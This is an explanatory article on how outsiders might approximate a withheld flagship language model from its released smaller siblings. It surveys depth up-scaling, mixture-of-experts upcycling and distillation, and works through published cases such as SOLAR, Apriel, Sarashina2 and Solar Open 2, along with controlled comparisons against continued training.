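# Approximating a withheld flagship AI model from its released smaller siblings

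## What is withheld, what is released, and what recovery would mean

Developers of large language models usually build them in families of different-sized models that share a design and much of their training. Some developers publish the weights of the smaller models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), so that anyone can download, run and alter them. They keep the largest and most capable model private, or sell access to it over the internet. This model is the family's flagship, and a smaller one with public weights is its sibling. Someone who has the sibling can try to approximate the flagship by copying layers to make the sibling deeper, copying parts of it into parallel "experts", merging it with other released models, or training it on the flagship's answers. How well this works matters to people who want a stronger model than they can download, and at least as much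 to anyone who counts on the flagship staying out of reach.

Meta's Llama 4 is a well-documented case. On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models of the family, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion, but withheld a third, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta credited the quality of the two released models to distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), with Behemoth as the teacher. The only reason Meta gave for withholding Behemoth was that it was still training.

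Behemoth's launch slipped from April to June and then to autumn or later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*, which relayed Wall Street Journal reporting. Meta's engineers had struggled to improve the model, and people inside the company doubted that it was ready. Meta never released it. Even on Meta's own early scores, Behemoth trailed several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. DeepSeek-R1's weights were already public, so anyone could download a model that scored higher on those tests without rebuilding Behemoth.

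### The families of 2026

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, the first model of its Qwen4 generation, on 16 November 2026. Customers can use it through an API (an interface that lets their programs send it requests) for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Smaller models built on the same technology were not yet open at launch, but Alibaba plans to open them later, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. Alibaba's post did not mention opening the Max model itself, according to a Korean summary of it, PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

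Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main body. So does its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba released in August, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes that release as an exception, because Alibaba had opened only smaller models since the Max line began in January 2025. Stan instead treats the closed flagship as a break with earlier practice. Because the Qwen3.8-Max weights are available, someone who wants to approximate Qwen4-Max can start from a model of nearly the same size and one generation older, so enlarging a small sibling may be the wrong place to begin.

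Meta's newer family, Muse, is the cleanest current example of a withheld flagship with a large released sibling. Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. In August, Mark Zuckerberg promised the weights of version 1.2, along with Muse Glimmer, a set of small models for laptops, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*. In early September, Meta had still not decided whether to do the same for version 1.3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented the company's most capable models, Muse Wonder, available through its API, and Muse Wonder Full, available only to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open,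 The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this model as the promised version 1.2, to which Meta had added extra safety training. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls the Wonder models closed and estimates that the safety training lowered the released model's score on a widely used index of capability by about one point.

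Thinking Machines Lab, former OpenAI executive Mira Murati's company, is a less certain case. It released its first large model with full weights in July 2026 (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). On 5 November it followed with Inkling 2 Small, a model of 594 billion parameters (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The weights were closed at first, and the company intended to publish them a week later, once outside testers had finished their safety work. The name implies a larger Inkling 2, but the company launched its second generation with only the small model, so calling the larger one a withheld flagship would be premature. Axios pointed out that the openness of the first Inkling does not settle what will happen to later models (*Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

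### Why developers hold weights back

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) sets out the safety argument at most length. The paper argues that release is irreversible and gives the model to attackers along with everyone else. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used to find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in early 2026. It concludes that access should widen in stages, for instance through a monitored API and early access for vetted defenders, with each stage depending on evidence from the one before. Similar fears of misuse led OpenAI to withhold the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, according to Axios.

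Thinking Machines Lab tested whether releasing the weights of the first Inkling would add material risk beyond what existing open models already pose. As part of this test, it fine-tuned the model to draw out the worst it could do. This is the right kind of test for recovery, because outsiders can also modify a released model. If they can turn a sibling into something close to the flagship, the sibling's own test scores understate the risk of releasing it, and withholding the flagship reduces risk less than it seems to. But fine-tuning is a modest intervention. To cover the possible routes to recovery, a developer would also have to assess what happens when somebody enlarges the model and trains it on trillions more tokens.

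Meta likewise made the release of Muse Spark Open conditional on risk thresholds, which the model met. This does not imply that Muse Wonder failed them.

Developers may also withhold a model because of its quality, which seems to have been the real reason in Behemoth's case. Commercial motives appear more in contracts than in announcements. Lambert explains that the Muse Spark Open licence requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta, and that other developers use similar clauses to claim a share when someone resells access to their models. A developer worried about resale of its second-best model has an obvious motive to withhold its best. This is an inference from the terms, however, and neither Alibaba's pricing nor Meta's subscription is a stated reason for withholding a model.

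### What is inside a model, and what training it takes

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers in it. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The loss measures the error in these predictions. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of about 2.3, and at 20 percent the loss would be about 1.6. Loss is convenient for researchers because it falls smoothly during training, but it is only loosely related to success on any particular task.

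The parameters are arranged in layers, often several dozen, and the text passes through them in order. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks usually contain most of the parameters.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer can contain many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Meta explains that each of Maverick's MoE layers sends every token through one shared expert and one of 128 routed experts. Developers therefore quote both a model's total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token. Maverick has 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. Scout also has 17 billion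 active parameters but only 16 experts, so its total is far smaller. Maverick can store more than Scout while doing roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token.

The active parameters determine most of the cost of training. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

with the result in arithmetic operations. The 6 comes from counting. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes two operations. Working out afterwards how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes four more. For the first Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens of pretraining, as Thinking Machines Lab gives them, the formula yields 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It leaves out the extra cost of attention over long texts and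 everything after pretraining. By the same rule Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters, needed about 17 times as much arithmetic per token as Maverick.

### What the sibling lacks

The most visible difference between the flagship and its smaller siblings is capacity. More parameters can hold more facts and skills. An outsider can add parameters in minutes by copying layers or experts, but training the larger model to use them takes compute, which is the main expense.

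A smaller model is not necessarily trained on less text. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta trained Scout, the smaller model, on 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on 22 trillion. Some of the text came from Facebook and Instagram posts, and the published weights do not include the training data.

Training after pretraining can also differ a good deal within one model family. For Behemoth, Meta discarded 95 percent of the example answers it had gathered for fine-tuning, compared with about half for the smaller models. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small this way on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and for many of them used another AI system to grade the model's approach. Someone who downloads the weights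 gets the result of this training but not the tasks or graders, and would need something like them to improve an enlarged model further.

One comparison suggests that capacity and later training interact. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort on two sets of tasks, one resembling what it had trained for after pretraining and one that it had not targeted. When the two models scored equally on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones, which Meta attributes to its larger and stronger base model. The evidence comes from Meta itself and covers only one pair of models, which may differ in other respects too. If the finding holds more widely, a model rebuilt at low cost could match the flagship on the tests its builders targeted and still fall short elsewhere.

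Qwen is the opposite case, a gap between two models whose main bodies are the same size. Deutscher reports that Qwen4-Max scores higher than Qwen3.8-Max on Alibaba's internal test of office work and uses up to 35 percent fewer tokens. Qwen4-Max also activates 71 billion parameters per token, down from 95 billion. It has 328 billion parameters outside the main body, which act as a kind of cache for frequent calculations. The improvement must come from design (including this cache), data or training, and copying layers supplies none of these.

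### The share of the gap recovered

To compare such different routes it helps to have one yardstick. On a given test, let the share of the gap recovered be

(rebuilt model's score − sibling's score) ÷ (flagship's score − sibling's score)

If the sibling scores 40, the flagship 80 and the rebuilt model 60, the rebuilt model has recovered 20 of the 40 points between them, a share of 50 percent. A rebuilt model that scores below the sibling gets a negative share, and one that beats the flagship gets more than 100 percent. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. If the flagship and sibling are two points apart, a one-point error in the rebuilt model's score changes the share by 50 percentage points.

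It also needs a sensible choice of test. Suppose a test has 90 routine tasks and 10 very hard ones.

| Tasks solved | Sibling | Rebuilt model | Flagship | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (90) | 60 | 81 | 84 | 88% |
| Very hard (10) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| All (100) | 60 | 81 | 90 | 70% |

The overall 70 percent figure is correct, but it is useless to anyone concerned with the bottom of the hard list. If a developer withholds a flagship because it can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the question is whether outsiders can rebuild that ability, and a good average on routine work is very little evidence either way.

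In real scores too, the apparent distance between two models depends on the difficulty of the test. In a comparison that Thinking Machines Lab published, Muse Spark Open scored 82.4 percent on one coding test and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 88.2 percent, which looks close. On another, FrontierCode, they scored 7.6 and 17.3 percent, and on Terminal Bench Science they scored 1.9 and 8.1 percent. The two models belong to different families, so these scores don't measure recovery.

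Part of the reason is that hard tasks are often long. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed. A sibling that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the task 0.6 percent of the time, while a flagship at 99 percent per step finishes it 37 percent of the time. A rebuilt model at 97 percent has recovered half the gap on single steps, but it finishes the task only about 5 percent of the time, which recovers roughly 12 percent of the gap on the whole task. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Real agents do correct some, so the true shortfall is probably smaller.

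Averages can also understate recovery. Someone who wants only one dangerous skill can spend the whole training budget on it, and the resulting model might come close to the flagship on that skill while scoring poorly on a broad test. A safety decision therefore has to use the share recovered on the tasks that prompted the concern.

### Whether outsiders can query the flagship

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still sell its answers. Anyone with an account can send questions to Qwen4-Max or Muse Wonder, measure the gap between the flagship and its released siblings, and train a sibling on the answers. But those answers carry less information than a developer has when it distils its own flagship. Meta trained Maverick using both the actual text and "soft targets", the probabilities that Behemoth, the teacher, assigned to the possible next tokens. API buyers usually see little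 more than the text, and the developer can watch for bulk collection and close accounts.

Behemoth never had a public API. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the developer's reported score for the flagship, and they can only try to approximate it by enlarging and merging public models, with whatever training data they can find. They may already have some of Behemoth's capability, because Meta used Behemoth to help train Maverick, which it then released. Maverick's score already reflects this help, so the remaining gap is smaller but no easier to close. Muse Wonder Full falls between the two situations. Subscribers can use it for coding through Meta's own tool, and Meta's usage limits determine how much training material they could gather that way.

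## Reports from developers who enlarged a released model

An outsider who has a sibling's weights but no access to the flagship can still make the sibling bigger. Several companies have enlarged public models and published how they did it. They wanted a stronger model than the one they could download, for less than the price of pretraining a new one. None of them set out to rebuild a withheld flagship, but an outsider trying to do so would probably start with the same methods.

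### Depth up-scaling: SOLAR 10.7B

In December 2023 the South Korean company Upstage released SOLAR 10.7B, a dense model with 10.7 billion parameters. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, made it from Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model whose weights the French company Mistral AI had published. They called the method depth up-scaling, and it goes like this:

1. Make two copies of the 32-layer model.
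2. Remove the last 8 layers of one copy, which leaves layers 1 to 24, and the first 8 layers of the other, which leaves layers 9 to 32.
3. Join them, so that the output of layer 24 in the first copy goes into layer 9 of the second. The new model has 48 layers, and layers 9 to 24 occur twice.
4. Continue pretraining the joined model on more text.

With *n* layers in the original and *m* removed from each copy, the result has 2(*n* − *m*) layers.

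Removing layers reduces the mismatch where the two copies meet. During the original training, each layer adapted to the output of the layer before it. If Upstage had stacked two whole copies, the output of layer 32, which is almost ready to become a prediction, would have gone into layer 1, which had only ever received unprocessed tokens. Removing 8 layers on each side of the join shortens this jump from 31 positions to 15. Kim and colleagues believe the smaller mismatch let further training repair the model quickly, but they did not test this with other values of *m*. They chose 8 mainly so that the model would fit their hardware, and more trials of continued pretraining would have cost too much.

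The joined model at first scored below Mistral 7B, then recovered quickly as pretraining continued. The paper's main text does not give a token count for this stage, which is an unfortunate omission because the stage accounts for nearly all the compute.

SOLAR's base model averaged 66.0 on six standard tests, against 61.0 for Mistral 7B. It was level with Qwen 14B (65.9) and behind Llama 2 70B (67.9) and Qwen 72B (73.6). More than half of the gain over Mistral 7B came from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that depends more on stored knowledge, it rose only from 64.2 to 65.5. Training on more mathematics can by itself improve a model's school arithmetic a lot, so it's hard to credit the added layers with much of the gain.

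Upstage then tuned the model to follow instructions and to prefer better answers, and merged some of the resulting versions. The tuned model averaged 74.2, above Qwen 72B and the tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B (72.6), Mistral's own mixture-of-experts model. The comparison with Qwen 72B favors SOLAR, because that Qwen model had no such tuning. Over half of the total improvement from tuning came from a 26-point rise on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On MMLU, the tuned SOLAR still trailed Qwen 72B by 11 points.

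### SOLAR and Mistral's withheld model

In the same month, Mistral AI offered three models through its API (*La Plateforme*, 2023). Two were open models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral. The best was its withheld flagship, a "prototype" called Mistral Medium, whose size and origin the company did not give. A general table of model scores on Hugging Face (2024) covers Mistral 7B Instruct, SOLAR and Mistral Medium on the same tests, so we can calculate how much of the gap between the two Mistral models SOLAR closed. The table below adds Starling-LM-7B-beta, which is Mistral 7B with tuning by other companies and researchers but no added layers.

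| Test | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | SOLAR (tuned) | Starling 7B beta | Mistral Medium | SOLAR's share | Starling's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1074 | 1066 | 1118 | 1146 | −11% | 61% |
| MT-Bench | 7.6 | 7.58 | 8.12 | 8.61 | −2% | 51% |
| MAGI-Hard | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 62.2 | 18% | 20% |
| EQ-Bench | 68.2 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 82.6 | 37% | 39% |
| MMLU | 60.8 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 75.3 | 37% | 30% |
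| GSM8K | 40.0 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 93% | 100% |

SOLAR recovered none of the gap on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, or on MT-Bench, which grades short conversations. Tuning is surely part of the reason. On the model card, *SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0*, Upstage warns that it tuned the model mainly for single questions and that it suits multi-turn chat less well. SOLAR does better on the other tests, up to 93 percent on GSM8K, but Starling does about as well on those without extra layers. The comparison is imperfect because Starling came out a few months later and benefited from newer tuning methods, but it still makes it hard to argue that SOLAR's 16 extra layers closed any of the gap.

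The link between Mistral 7B and Mistral Medium is loose, because they share a developer but nothing in Mistral's announcement shows that they share a design or training data. The MMLU and GSM8K figures for Mistral Medium probably come from Mistral's own tests of the untuned model, which makes those two shares rougher than the rest.

Other developers copied the method. *XMainframe* (2024) joins two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a 30-layer programming model, after removing 6 layers from each, which gives a model with 48 layers and 10.5 billion parameters. The Chinese company 01.AI used a variant, described in *Yi* (2024), and duplicated layers 12 to 28 of its own Yi-6B to make Yi-9B. According to 01.AI, the duplication itself did little harm. The company then trained the larger model on about 800 billion tokens, about 70 percent of them newly collected and carefully selected, so Yi-9B differs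 from Yi-6B in training data as well as depth.

### Upcycling

Depth up-scaling makes every token pass through more layers, so running the model costs more in proportion. Upcycling adds parameters in parallel instead, and turns a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, set out the procedure in a diagram. In each layer that is to become a mixture-of-experts layer, the developer

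1. copies the feed-forward block several times, once for each expert;
2. keeps the attention part and everything else as they were;
3. adds a router, whose weights start at random, since the dense model has none to copy;
4. continues pretraining.

One might think that a random router would wreck the model, but at the start it makes no difference which experts the router picks. For an input *x*, a mixture-of-experts layer computes

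*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, *E* is an expert's output and the *g*'s are the weights that the router gives them. At first every expert is the same copied block *E*, so *y* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + …) × *E*(*x*). If the weights add up to 1, this is simply *E*(*x*), the output of the old feed-forward block, and the enlarged model starts exactly where the dense model stopped.

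The condition on the weights matters in practice because some designs spread the weight over all the experts and then drop the ones they don't use. With eight experts, nearly equal weights and two experts chosen, the remaining weights add up to about a quarter, so the layer's output shrinks to about a quarter of the size the next layer was trained on. Unless the developer rescales the weights, the model loses the advantage of the smooth start.

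An enlarged model that starts smoothly is not yet better than the original, because its eight identical experts hold no more information than one. The experts diverge only as the router sends them different tokens and training changes each one differently, which can be slow. Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) report in *Drop-Upcycling* that upcycled models gain early but then improve more slowly than models trained from scratch. They propose scrambling part of each copy at the start so that the experts diverge sooner.

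The largest public example is Sarashina2-8x70B, from the Japanese company SB Intuitions. In June 2024, the company announced that it was working on a model of 390 billion parameters, to be ready by the end of the fiscal year (SB Intuitions, 2024). In November it released Sarashina2-8x70B, which it had made by upcycling its own Sarashina2-70B with eight experts, according to a press note (SB Intuitions, 2024). The company's model list gives the model's size as 465 billion parameters (SB Intuitions, *Sarashina*).

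The enlarged model's total of 465 billion parameters is 6.6 times the original's 70 billion. The increase is less than eightfold because only the feed-forward blocks multiply. The total implies that these blocks make up about 80 percent of the dense model. The number of active parameters grows far less. If the router picks two experts for each token, a common choice, about 126 billion parameters are active, 1.8 times as many as before.

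SB Intuitions' model card, *Sarashina2-8x70B*, doesn't show how much better the model became. The company lists Japanese and English web text as the training data and asks for 16 high-end Nvidia GPUs to run the model, but gives no token count or test scores. It released the model without instruction tuning and promised details later. The release is therefore good evidence that a company can upcycle at this scale, but almost no evidence of how much capability it gains. SB Intuitions passed its target of 390 billion parameters within five months, but this doesn't show a gain in capability, because copying can produce any parameter count.

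### What ServiceNow added to a 12-billion-parameter model

The fullest account of an enlargement comes from ServiceNow, an American business-software company, which had data and advice from Nvidia. In *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker*, Radhakrishna, Parikh, Sarda and colleagues (2025) describe enlarging an open model, Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407, from 12 billion to 15 billion parameters, the most they thought sensible for a single high-end GPU.

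The developers tried several ways of adding parameters. Widening the feed-forward blocks gave a highly unstable start, so they set that aside. To add depth, they tested plain copies of existing layers as well as new layers made by averaging or otherwise blending them. Copying layers from the middle of the stack gave the lowest loss at the start of training, so they chose that method. This fits the reasoning behind SOLAR, which also repeats the middle layers but not those at either end.

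The enlarged model did worse than the original until ServiceNow trained it further. To keep a model from losing old abilities while it learns new ones, developers usually mix in some of the original training text, known as replay data. Mistral had not released that text, a problem any outsider would have with a sibling model, so ServiceNow used an existing open collection instead. That collection made up half of the mix, and the rest came from web pages, technical literature, code and mathematics. The run used 100 billion tokens.

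By the end of this training, the enlarged model beat Mistral-Nemo on 11 of 12 tests. Between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, its score rose from 75 to 85 percent on GSM8K, from 68 to 72 on MMLU and from 30 to 42 on the programming test HumanEval, but barely changed on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. All the new layers were in place throughout, so these gains came with the additional training text. The extra layers may have helped the model use that text, but the curves cannot show whether they did. The scores are also a bit uncertain, because a later table in the same paper gives the model 78.5 percent on GSM8K before the next stage, presumably under different test conditions.

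ServiceNow then trained the model on another 68 billion tokens, mostly worked reasoning in mathematics, science and code. To measure the effect of this stage, the team applied the same small fine-tuning run, on 15,000 examples, to the versions of the model from before and after it. The table compares those two results with those of the final model and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba with about twice as many parameters.

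| Test | Enlarged model, small fine-tuning | After 68 billion more tokens, same fine-tuning | Final Apriel-Nemotron | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.0 | 58.0 | 73.3 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.4 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 68.7 |
| MATH-500 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 37.2 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

The model has 15 billion parameters in all three Apriel columns, so the added layers did not directly contribute to the differences in score between them. On AIME 2024, training on the 68 billion tokens of reasoning text added 42 points, and larger-scale fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging added another 15. ServiceNow did not test whether the 12-billion-parameter original would have reached the same scores with the same training. It made models of 8 and 10 billion parameters by removing layers from the original, found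 that their reasoning lagged, and concluded that size matters. But removing layers damages a model, so this is weak evidence that adding them helps.

The final model was strongest on mathematics. It beat OpenAI's o1-mini on both AIME tests and came close to QwQ-32B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 73.4 against 79.0 for QwQ-32B and 80.3 for o1-mini. This is roughly what to expect if a modest enlargement and good training data can teach a model to reason through problems more easily than they can supply missing knowledge.

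### Apriel-1.5 and a second flagship

Two months later ServiceNow repeated the exercise with a model that also reads images. Radhakrishna, Tiwari, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker*, increased the language layers of Mistral's Pixtral-12B from 40 to 48, again with half the training text standing in for the original data. After further pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on millions of answers with explicit reasoning, written by open models, chiefly OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used no reinforcement learning. As the paper's subtitle, "Mid-training is all you need", indicates, they attribute the gains to mid-training, by which they mean both the continued pretraining and the fine-tuning.

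On the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests, Apriel-1.5 scored 51.6. ServiceNow's comparison table also has two reasoning models from Mistral: Magistral Medium 1.2, which Mistral kept closed, at 52.1, and the open Magistral Small 1.2 at 43.0. If one takes Magistral Small as the sibling, Apriel-1.5 recovered 95 percent of the gap. (With ServiceNow's own measurement of its model, 50, the share is 77 percent.)

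This result is not the striking success for enlargement that it appears to be, partly because the average hides large differences between tests. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench Telecom, Apriel-1.5 scored 68.4 against Magistral Medium's 52, a share of 168 percent. Its share was 11 percent on both MMLU-Pro and a test of reasoning over long documents. On the long-document test, Apriel-1.5 scored 20 and Magistral Medium scored 51.3.

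Much of what Apriel-1.5 learned also came from outside Mistral's family. Its main teacher, gpt-oss-120b, scored 58.0 on the same index, well above Magistral Medium, and its weights were public, so ServiceNow didn't need the withheld model. ServiceNow started from Pixtral-12B, which is older and smaller than Magistral Small. This makes the result more impressive as engineering, but less useful for measuring how close a sibling can get to its flagship by adding layers.

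### Why Upstage stopped enlarging

Upstage, which coined the term "depth up-scaling", trained a later model from scratch. Solar Open, released in January 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the company based the size on its budget of 480 Nvidia B200 GPUs for three months, which made a model of about 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters feasible.

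Language was probably a large part of why Upstage didn't build on older weights. Upstage wanted a model that was good at Korean, and most leading models have tokenizers (components that cut text into tokens) that split Korean into many small pieces. On ordinary answers, its new tokenizer fits 36 percent more Korean text into each token than that of gpt-oss. But the part of a model that reads tokens in and writes them out is tied to one tokenizer, so a developer who changes the tokenizer has to train that part again. Upstage also wanted a mixture-of-experts design, which SOLAR didn't have.

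At the time, the company still expected to enlarge Solar Open later to about 200 billion parameters by depth up-scaling. In July 2026 it instead produced Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and the same number of layers as before, 48. According to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company carried over only 5.7 billion parameters, or 2.3 percent of the new model. These were mainly the parts that read and write tokens, much of the attention, and the one expert in each layer that processes every token. Three-quarters of the layers got a less compute-intensive kind of attention, suited to very long texts, in which many of the old weights had no counterpart.

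Upstage increased the number of routed experts from 128 to 320 and started all 320 at random, discarding its own trained experts even though it had good reason to reuse them. The 128 old experts do not map neatly onto 320 new ones, and the company feared that duplicating the old experts would leave the new ones too similar to specialise, which is the same weakness that upcycling has.

Upstage tested the benefit of the partial reuse on a slightly smaller model of 200 billion parameters, this time with a proper control. It compared two runs that differed only in their starting weights. The run with the inherited weights reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while the run from random weights needed 21.5 billion. The total saving depends on how this gap changes later in training. If the ratio of 1.7 held to the end of pretraining, the roughly 12 trillion tokens used to train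 Solar Open 2 would be equivalent to 20 trillion from random weights. If the saving stayed at 9 billion tokens, it would be less than 0.1% of the run. The ratio was still growing at the end of the data Upstage published, but those data cover only the very beginning of training.

Upstage did something close to a whole new pretraining. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, Solar Open 2 took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, three-quarters of what its predecessor took. Upstage evidently thought the new design was worth the expense. In small-scale tests, models with the new architecture reached 55 percent on MMLU after 210 billion tokens, while the old architecture needed 671 billion. A developer who enlarges old weights in the usual way keeps the old architecture and gives up such savings. So would an outsider working from a sibling whose design lags behind the flagship's, as Qwen3.8-Max's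 does behind Qwen4-Max's.

### The distance to a flagship

SOLAR, Yi-9B and XMainframe are each about one and a half times the size of the model they came from, and the Apriel models about one and a quarter. Behemoth had 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick. To match that ratio with SOLAR's method, a developer would have to apply it seven times, since 1.5⁷ is about 17, and a 32-layer model would end up with nearly 550 layers. Large models are wider as well as deeper, and ServiceNow tried widening but set it aside. Upcycling makes it easier to reach a high total parameter count, but in the Sarashina example, with two experts per token, it less than doubled the active parameters. No developer in these reports attempted a tenfold enlargement, though nothing in them rules it out.

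The missing controls are a problem even for small increases in model size. Neither Upstage, with SOLAR, nor ServiceNow trained a model of the final size from scratch for comparison, and neither reports training the original model on the same extra text without the extra layers. ServiceNow states that its enlargement took less than 20 percent of the compute of training from scratch. The enlargement used 100 billion tokens, so the claim holds if training the same model from scratch would take more than 500 billion. That is a short run for a model of this size, so the claim is easy to believe. It excludes the compute Mistral had already used, which is reasonable for a developer who gets the weights for free. It does not show that the enlarged model is as good as one trained from scratch would have been.

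The published cases are also presumably the ones that went well, because a company has little reason to write up an enlarged model that never recovers enough to outperform the original.

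## Controlled comparisons of enlarging a model and training from scratch

SOLAR and the Apriel models were released without the control runs that would show whether enlarging them had helped. Other researchers have done such runs, mostly on smaller models. Some kept training the original model on the same additional text, which tests whether adding parameters helped. Others trained a model of the final size from random weights, which tests whether reusing the old weights helped. An enlarged model can perform better than one of these baselines and worse than the other.

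The answer also depends on whether the original model's training is counted. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-MoE*, treat that training as a sunk cost if somebody else has already paid for it, but count both stages if a developer trains a small model in order to enlarge it. An outsider with a downloaded sibling is in the first position, but researchers assume the second in several of the savings they advertise.

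### More parameters or more training

The largest comparison with continued training is in Nvidia's *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia took Nemotron-4 15B, a dense model it had trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained both the dense model and two upcycled versions of it on the same additional trillion tokens. One version had 64 small experts and used 8 per token, which took as much arithmetic per token as the dense model. The other had 8 full-size experts and used 2 per token, which took more.

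| Model | Loss on held-out text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original Nemotron-4 15B | 1.623 | 59.3 |
| Dense, 1 trillion more tokens | 1.377 | 65.3 |
| Upcycled, same arithmetic per token | 1.320 | 66.2 |
| Upcycled, more arithmetic per token | 1.306 | 67.6 |

Upcycling helped, but the additional training helped far more. With equal compute, the upcycled model gained 6.9 points on MMLU and the dense model gained 6.0. The paper's abstract compares 67.6 with 65.3, a difference that also includes the benefit of the upcycled model's extra compute. If the same proportions held for the Apriel models, most of their improvement after enlargement would have come from the new text.

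*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022), the Google paper that introduced upcycling, reported a similar comparison two years earlier. The researchers started with T5, an older language model in which one half reads the input and the other writes the output. They turned its 248-million-parameter version into a 2.0-billion-parameter MoE model by putting 32 experts in every second layer. After 55 percent more training, this model beat its dense counterpart on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. An upcycled version of the 783-million-parameter T5 also beat its dense counterpart after 46 percent more training. The margins were between 1.5 and 2 points. With only a little extra training, the upcycled and dense models performed about the same.

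Komatsuzaki and colleagues also compared the two main ways of enlarging a model. They repeated layers of the 248-million-parameter T5 until it ran about as slowly as the upcycled model. The deeper model soon overtook the original but stayed behind the upcycled one. However, the experiment is small and old.

### How soon a model trained from scratch catches up

A model trained from random weights starts far behind an upcycled one but improves faster. In the T5 experiment, catching up took about 120 percent of the compute used to train the original dense model.

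In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained from scratch caught up much earlier. They upcycled OLMo-1B, a dense model from the Allen Institute for AI that had seen 2 trillion tokens, into a model with 8 experts, 2 of them active. They trained it on 610 billion more tokens alongside a model of the same architecture that started from random weights. The model from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead by about 600 billion. They put the catch-up point at 25 percent of the original model's budget, compared with the earlier figure of 120 percent.

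Part of the conflict arises because one paper's 25 percent is a share of tokens, while the other's 120 percent is a share of computing time. A model with two active experts uses more compute per token than a dense one, about 1.7 times as much by Wei and colleagues' estimate for their own design. At that rate, 500 billion tokens would take a little over 40 percent of the compute spent on OLMo-1B.

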